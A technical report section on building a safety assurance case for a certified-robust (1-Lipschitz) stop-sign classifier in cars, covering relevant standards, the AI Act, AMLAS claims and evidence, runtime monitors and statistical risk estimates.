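Two ISO documents matter most for a sign classifier in a car. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun makes a working camera system misread a sign. The developer must identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour, test the known hazardous scenarios, and look for unknown ones. The developer also sets the acceptance criteria.

A certificate can support the part of this work that concerns small disturbances such as sensor noise. But most unknown scenarios involve unusual scenes, objects or weather, and the developer still needs simulation and driving data for these.

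ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and the older standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, to AI. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then builds an assurance argument from evidence that the component meets them. For a robustness certificate, the vehicle analysis has to show first that noise of a certain size could cause a dangerous misreading. That analysis determines the required radius, so an engineer can't start from the radius a network happens to achieve and look for a hazard to match.

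Both documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. Neither prescribes a certified radius or a general pass mark for robustness.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act allows backup or fail-safe plans for this purpose. The security provisions mention adversarial examples, so a robustness certificate fits most naturally there. But the article does not specify a norm, radius or minimum accuracy, and it gives no preference to proof over testing.

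The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

Article 15 applies only indirectly to cars and aircraft. They remain under their own safety laws, and the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds AI rules under those laws. EASA's proposal is part of that process for aviation. Citing Article 15 alone doesn't satisfy the vehicle rules, but the article indicates what future rules are likely to cover. Article 15 would apply directly to some other perception systems, such as cameras used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

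Harmonised European standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more specific. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows the standard can presume compliance with the requirements it covers. These standards are still in development. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness about how the responsible organisations work. A European committee on AI collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2, but that alone does not give developers who follow it a presumption of compliance.

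### The requirements compared

| Document | Binding? | Numerical threshold? | Proof or test? | Who chooses the perturbation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No | No | Proof | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | No | No, the developer sets one | Test | The developer |
| EASA concept paper | No | No, the applicant sets one | Mainly test, with proof as a promising addition | The applicant, to represent the operational design domain |
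| EASA ForMuLA report | No | No | Proof supported by statistics | Depends on the use case |
| SAE International and EUROCAE ED-324/ARP6983, draft | No, but authorities may accept it as a means of compliance | None in the 2025 presentation | Based on measured performance | The applicant, from system requirements |
| FAA research report | No | No | No general preference | Left open |
| ISO 21448 | Not by itself | No, the developer sets acceptance criteria | Mainly tests and simulation, with analysis | The developer |
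| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not by itself | No | Both can support the assurance argument | The developer, from vehicle hazards |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes for high-risk systems, but only indirectly for cars and aircraft | No | No preference | The provider, unless later standards specify it |

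## What would an assurance argument built on these certificates look like?

An argument that camera noise won't make a car miss a stop sign needs at least five claims, and a Lipschitz certificate proves only one of them. The others concern the hazard, the camera, the software and the rest of the vehicle. Engineers must also show that the classifier reads signs correctly, and this requirement limits the whole argument.

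### Where a proof fits in AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component while developing the component itself. The process has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers take safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system and assign some of them to the component.
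2. Requirements: they translate these into properties that they can measure on a model, always including performance and robustness.
3. Data: they specify, collect and check the data.
4. Learning: they train the model and record their reasons for each choice.
5. Verification: they check the model against every requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: they install the model in the system, test it there and monitor it.

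Each AMLAS stage has an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims that engineers fill in for their own system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses AMLAS to build a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. According to the paper, the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. A robustness certificate would supply part of one of these items, the verification results.

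In the AMLAS verification stage, engineers can use tests, proofs or both. If they use a proof, they must also (1) justify that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and (2) show that the mathematical model behaves like the trained network and that its assumptions hold in operation. AMLAS does not develop the second obligation further.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing a network tolerates changes below 0.06 in the pixel values of one image tells a user little about how it will cope with rain. They consider such a result meaningful only when someone translates ε into terms that matter for the application. An argument for the sign classifier therefore has to connect ε to something physical, and sensor noise is the best candidate.

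### Five claims for the stop-sign classifier

Suppose a car's camera delivers 10 frames a second. A detector finds each sign and cuts out a 32 × 32 colour picture, which a 1-Lipschitz network classifies. The car operates in daylight and dry weather. The developers choose ε = 36/255, or 0.141, so the minimum certified margin is 0.20. The hazard is that the car enters a junction without stopping because the network misclassified a stop sign.

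Each claim below comes with its evidence and the doubt most likely to defeat it. *Safe AI* (2022) calls this approach eliminative induction, in which removing sources of doubt increases confidence in a case.

#### Claim 1: noise could cause the hazard, so its effect needs a limit

The evidence is a hazard analysis that traces a path from noise to harm. Noise alters the picture, the classifier reports "speed limit", the planning software receives no instruction to stop, and the car enters the junction. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses two established techniques for this analysis. A hazard and operability study searches systematically for ways a system can deviate from its intended behaviour. A fault tree works backwards from an accident through the combinations of causes that could produce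 it. The paper uses the results to divide a safety target for the whole system into targets for its components. *The missing link* (2021) offers a template for the part of the argument that connects a perception component to the safety of the automated driving system.

The most likely defeater is that noise rarely causes misreadings, so limiting its effect removes very little risk. This doubt is serious because random noise several times larger than a certified radius can be harmless. The engineers can answer it only by keeping the claim narrow. Glare, faded paint and dirt need their own requirements and evidence, and the fault tree should show how much of the total risk comes from noise. If that share is tiny, the certificate may not be worth the accuracy lost by using a 1-Lipschitz network.

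The analysis should also separate dangerous errors from inconvenient ones. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. Here, misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign can cause the hazard, while the opposite error causes an unnecessary stop.

#### Claim 2: the noise stays within ε

To support this claim, the engineers point the camera at fixed signs and record several hundred frames of each. They average each sign's frames to approximate a noise-free picture, then measure how far each frame lies from that average after applying the car's cropping and resizing.

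Suppose the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 grey levels in each of the 3,072 values. Its L2 size is then about 0.109 and varies little from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, because thousands of independent errors largely even out. An ε of 0.141 is more than 20 standard deviations above the average, so the noise in practically every frame is within ε.

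The most likely defeater is increased noise from a hot sensor or a higher gain setting. Because the noise evens out across the pixels, the limit is abrupt. Practically every frame is within ε when the noise is 0.6 grey levels, but practically none is at 0.7. The claim could therefore fail for a whole afternoon even if the camera passed every laboratory test.

The car can monitor gain and temperature and adjust ε to match the noise. A global Lipschitz constant makes this easy, because the minimum margin needed to certify any ε is √2 · L · ε. If the noise doubles to one grey level, its L2 size is about 0.22. The car can then switch to an ε of 0.25, which raises the minimum margin to 0.35. The stop sign with a margin of 0.34 would no longer be certified, and the car would use its fallback.

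#### Claim 3: the bound is valid for the network in the car

The evidence is a Lipschitz bound computed from the final stored weights by a method that overestimates rather than underestimates, plus an allowance for rounding error. AMLAS requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development, so someone who did not train the network should check the bound.

A likely defeater is that the car runs a different network from the one the engineers certified, perhaps after a software update or a conversion to 8-bit arithmetic. To rule this out, the developers can store a cryptographic hash of the weights with the certificate and have the car reject any weights file whose hash does not match. They should also recompute the bound for every release and rerun a set of test images on the car's hardware.

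#### Claim 4: a picture above the minimum margin keeps its class

This follows mathematically from claim 3. Together with claim 2, it applies to live frames. If a frame's margin exceeds 0.20, the classifier would assign the same class to a noise-free image of the same scene.

The theorem has no counterexamples, but people may misunderstand it. A manager who sees "certified: speed limit" may conclude that the sign is a speed limit sign. The wording "noise did not change this reading" is accurate and hard to mistake for a claim about the sign itself.

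The hazard also permits a narrower check that rejects fewer frames. Suppose "speed limit" scores 0.50, "give way" 0.42 and "stop" 0.10. The margin between the top two is 0.08, so the ordinary rule abstains. But "speed limit" leads "stop" by 0.40, twice the minimum, so "stop" cannot be the top class in the noise-free picture. The check does not determine which of the other signs is in the picture.

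#### Claim 5: the vehicle handles the remaining frames safely

When the classifier abstains, the car has a limited time to find another answer. Suppose it travels at 50 km/h, can first read a sign from 40 metres and brakes comfortably at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 24 metres to stop, which leaves 16 metres, or about 1.1 seconds. The classifier has about 11 frames to produce a certified reading. After that, the car should start braking as if the sign were a stop sign. The evidence for the claim would be simulations and recorded drives that show this rule working.

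The main doubt is that abstentions on the same sign tend to occur in runs, so the deadline may pass much more often than the average abstention rate suggests. Engineers can address this by measuring the longest run of abstentions for each sign. They also need to count unnecessary stops, since a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

The fallback has a blind spot. If the detector never finds the sign, the classifier receives no picture and has nothing to abstain on.

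### What the certificate contributes to each claim

| Claim | Support from the certificate | What else the engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Noise could cause the hazard | None | Hazard analysis |
| Noise stays within ε | None | Camera measurements and monitoring |
| The bound is valid for the network in the car | Partial: a proof can cover the calculation | Control of the weights, software and hardware |
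| A picture above the minimum margin keeps its class | Full, if the bound is valid | Correct code for the margin check |
| The vehicle handles the remaining frames safely | Partial: it identifies those frames | Tests of the fallback |
| The reading is correct | None for a live frame | Labelled tests on independent signs |
| The detector finds the sign | None | Separate tests of the detector |

### Test pictures and live frames

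Engineers can compute certificates in the laboratory on test pictures, in the car on every frame, or both. The two uses support different claims.

A certificate for a test picture covers only the pictures within its radius, and even a second photograph of the same sign from almost the same place would normally fall outside that radius. The laboratory results therefore support only statistical claims about performance on the road, and only if the test signs are representative.

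That inference depends mainly on how representative the data are. Dong and colleagues address this with a reliability model that combines robustness evidence with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. The model estimates the probability that the classifier will misclassify a random input in operation. It divides the inputs into small regions, estimates the share of errors in each, and weights these shares by the operational profile.

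A simplified example with three large groups shows why the weights matter:

| Kind of sign | Share of signs in operation | Certified but wrong | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Faded | 8% | 0.5% | 0.040% |
| Partly hidden | 2% | 5% | 0.100% |
| All signs | 100% | – | 0.149% |

A test set with equal numbers of each kind of sign would give an error rate of 1.8%, about 12 times too high, while one with only clean signs would give 0.01%, about 15 times too low. Partly hidden signs make up only 2% of signs but account for two-thirds of the errors, so the engineers should collect more images of those first.

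Dong and colleagues go further and question the value of yes-or-no certificates. They argue that proving that no adversarial examples exist is neither necessary nor realistic, because every practical application accepts some risk. They would rather know what proportion of nearby inputs cause an error. This argument is good when the perturbations are random noise but weaker when an attacker chooses them. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a yes-or-no answer is also realistic for many individual frames and takes almost no extra computation.

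Because these certificates take little computation, the car can check each frame as it drives. Each certificate applies to the frame being checked, so the stability claim doesn't depend on whether the test set was representative. However, the car must respond sensibly to every frame that fails the check. If it acts on all readings instead, the engineers can claim only that noise will change no more than an estimated percentage of them.

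### Runtime monitors based on Lipschitz bounds

#### Detecting attacks by their small margins

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a system can reject manipulated images while it is running. Its detector is guaranteed to reject every image that a change within ε has pushed into a different class. An image that close to another class must have a small margin, so with a valid global Lipschitz constant the detector is the abstention rule in claim 4.

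They tested this on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, the 1-Lipschitz design described earlier. All three rules in the table rejected every successful attack in the tests, but they differed in how many unaltered pictures they also rejected.

| L2 size | Margin test with a global constant | Test using SortNet's own certified radius | Test with a local estimate of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 10.1% |
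| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 40.7% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 63.5% |

Protection at 0.1 would cost the car about one clean frame in ten. At 1.0, the fully certified detector rejects nearly everything. (The paper's discussion gives a range of 35–41% for the certified detector at 0.5, but those figures match the detectors that use local estimates.)

The first two rules both reject a picture when its margin falls below some multiple of ε, so with the same network and the same multiple they would reject the same pictures. The gap between their rejection rates may come from the norm. SortNet's design limits its Lipschitz constant in the L-infinity norm, which on its own justifies a threshold of 2ε but not the lower √2 · ε. An assessor should establish the cause before relying on the lower rates.

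For ordinary networks, which have no useful global bound, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local constant from the picture and a slightly altered copy. On one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected all the attacks tested at ε = 0.1, along with about 30% of clean pictures. The condition for a formal guarantee held for about 75% of the attacks. Checking that condition requires the original picture, which a car under attack never has, so there is no way to tell on the road which decisions the guarantee covers. These results therefore belong with the test evidence in a safety case.

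Speed is also a constraint, because at 10 frames a second the car has 0.1 seconds for each frame. On a single graphics processor, the faster of the two estimating detectors took 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and the other took 0.15.

#### Answering only when the label is forced

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) uses Lipschitz bounds for a different kind of abstention. The method starts with a fixed set of images, has a person label a few, and considers every final layer that fits those labels and respects a Lipschitz limit. It labels another image only if all these final layers agree on its label.

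For example, suppose a labelled stop sign has a margin of at least 1.5, and margins can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between the pictures' internal features. Every final layer that meets these conditions must classify any picture whose features are less than 0.75 away as "stop". Farther away, the stop sign may not determine the label, and the method abstains unless other labelled pictures do.

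With labels for only 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the method could label up to 80% of the collection. But it needs the whole collection in advance, so it can't process a live camera stream. It measures distances between internal features, not pixels, so it provides no evidence about sensor noise. Khosravani states that agreement among the final layers does not guarantee correctness, since they could all be wrong together. The method could help engineers label recorded drives, with people checking a sample of the results.

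#### Checking the model behind the fallback

Claim 5 depends on how the car brakes, which engineers usually predict with a model that has unknown parameters, such as tyre grip. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) checks whether such a model could have produced the behaviour that sensors record. It tries random parameter values, and if one of them reproduces the recording within a permitted error, the recording is certainly consistent with the model.

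If a parameter value fails a trial, the Lipschitz constant rules out nearby values too. Suppose the prediction is off by 0.5, the permitted error is 0.1, and the model's output changes by at most 2 per unit of parameter change. No parameter value within (0.5 − 0.1)/2, or 0.2, of the one tried can fit the recording. As failed trials accumulate, the program estimates how much of the parameter range they have ruled out and reports this as its confidence that the model is wrong.

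A loose bound also makes each failed trial less informative. If the bound is 10 times too large and the model has three parameters, each failed trial rules out a region 1,000 times smaller. Carpenter and colleagues tested the program on two simulated vehicles and a physical model car. The program monitors models of physical behaviour, not image classifiers, but it could warn that the road has become too slippery for the 24-metre stopping distance.

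### From frames to hours of driving

Suppose the engineers test the classifier on 10,000 independent pictures and find none that is both certified and misclassified. By the 3/n rule, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 3 in 10,000 frames. The camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so if every frame showed a sign, there could still be about 11 certified misreadings an hour. To lower that limit to one in 1,000 hours, the engineers would need about 108 million independent tests without such an error.

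A larger certified radius would not improve this figure, because these errors are stable. Once the noise is within ε, the classifier's correctness limits the claim, and only more labelled signs can tighten that claim.

#### Frames that fail together

Most frames don't show a sign. If the car passes 20 signs an hour and sees each one in 20 frames, the classifier handles 400 frames an hour, and the limit allows one wrong frame about every 8 hours. The danger depends on how the errors are distributed. Single wrong frames would be easy to ignore. But if the classifier tends to misread a sign in all 20 frames or in none, the same error rate means one completely misread sign every 167 hours, which is far more dangerous.

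Correlation between pictures also weakens the test. If the 10,000 pictures show only 500 different signs, with 20 frames of each, the engineers may have as few as 500 independent results. The limit then rises to 3/500, or 0.6% of signs, which allows one misread sign about every 8 hours. The engineers can't estimate how strongly errors cluster from a test with no errors, so the cautious choice is to count signs instead of frames.

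#### Tracking

A car can combine its readings over time. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who briefly disappears behind an object. Since people don't vanish, the system can ignore a gap of a few frames. A sign reader can require three matching readings before it acts. If each reading had a 3 in 10,000 probability of error, the probability of three errors in a row would be about 3 in 100 billion if errors were independent, but still 3 in 10,000 if they always occurred together.

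This reduces the value of the certificate. Random sensor noise mostly changes from frame to frame, so tracking already removes most of its effect. Tracking fails against persistent disturbances, such as faded paint or a sticker, but most of these also lie outside the certified radius. The certificate adds most against small disturbances that could persist across frames, such as a fixed pattern in the sensor or a digital attack.

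#### Other sensors

AMLAS allows engineers to set a weaker requirement for a machine-learning component when other kinds of component provide redundancy. Suppose a map lists 99% of stop signs. If its omissions were independent of the classifier's errors, both would fail on about 3 signs in a million, or one every 17,000 hours at 20 signs an hour. But a temporary stop sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map and may also look unusual. For such signs the map provides almost no redundancy, so the combined error rate is close to the classifier's own, which may be higher than average. A second camera has a similar weakness, because low sun can blind both cameras.

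#### Calculating the risk for the whole vehicle

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, show how to estimate a vehicle's safety from its perception errors, using an automatic emergency brake as the example. They model the car's motion and controller separately from its perception. For perception, they use labelled data to estimate a range for the probability of detecting an obstacle in each situation. A program then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that any values in those ranges allow. In tests with an artificial detector and with a real one in a driving simulator, the method gave cautious estimates, whereas simpler methods did not.

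Adapting this to the sign classifier would require a third output, "no certified reading", alongside "stop" and "not stop". In models of this type, the probabilities at each step depend only on the current state, so a dirty lens that spoils every frame must be part of the state. Otherwise the calculation will treat the errors it causes as independent.

### When conditions change

Measurements from one city may not apply in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, account for this uncertainty in the guarantee. They calculate a minimum probability of safety for a model of the system, then use new data to estimate the probability that the model still fits. For example, they might find that the car is at least 99% likely to behave safely if the model applies, and that there is a 95% chance that it does.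 A reader can then see whether the weakness lies in the system or in its assumptions. They tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simple simulated car, but not in real traffic.

Conditions can also change within a single drive. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) study a self-parking car that must avoid pedestrians. They analyze the hazards to derive a list of measurable conditions, such as rainfall, visibility in fog, light and speed. A statistical model combines these measurements with information about the object detector to update an estimate of safety as the car moves. Camera gain and temperature would belong on such a list for the sign classifier, because claim 2 depends on them.

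In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking each claim in an assurance case to a monitor that can reopen it. They have built the pre-deployment part for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. When the results of a proof change, their software rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. Their proofs come from model checkers, which explore a system's possible behaviours, but the same kind of link could use a Lipschitz bound.

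In the stop-sign case, sensor noise above 0.65 grey levels would mean re-examining claim 2. Claim 4 would still be mathematically true, but until the car switched to a larger ε, it would no longer show that noise had not changed a reading. New weights would mean re-examining claim 3, and a new stop-sign design would mean repeating the tests of correctness, even if every certificate stayed the same.
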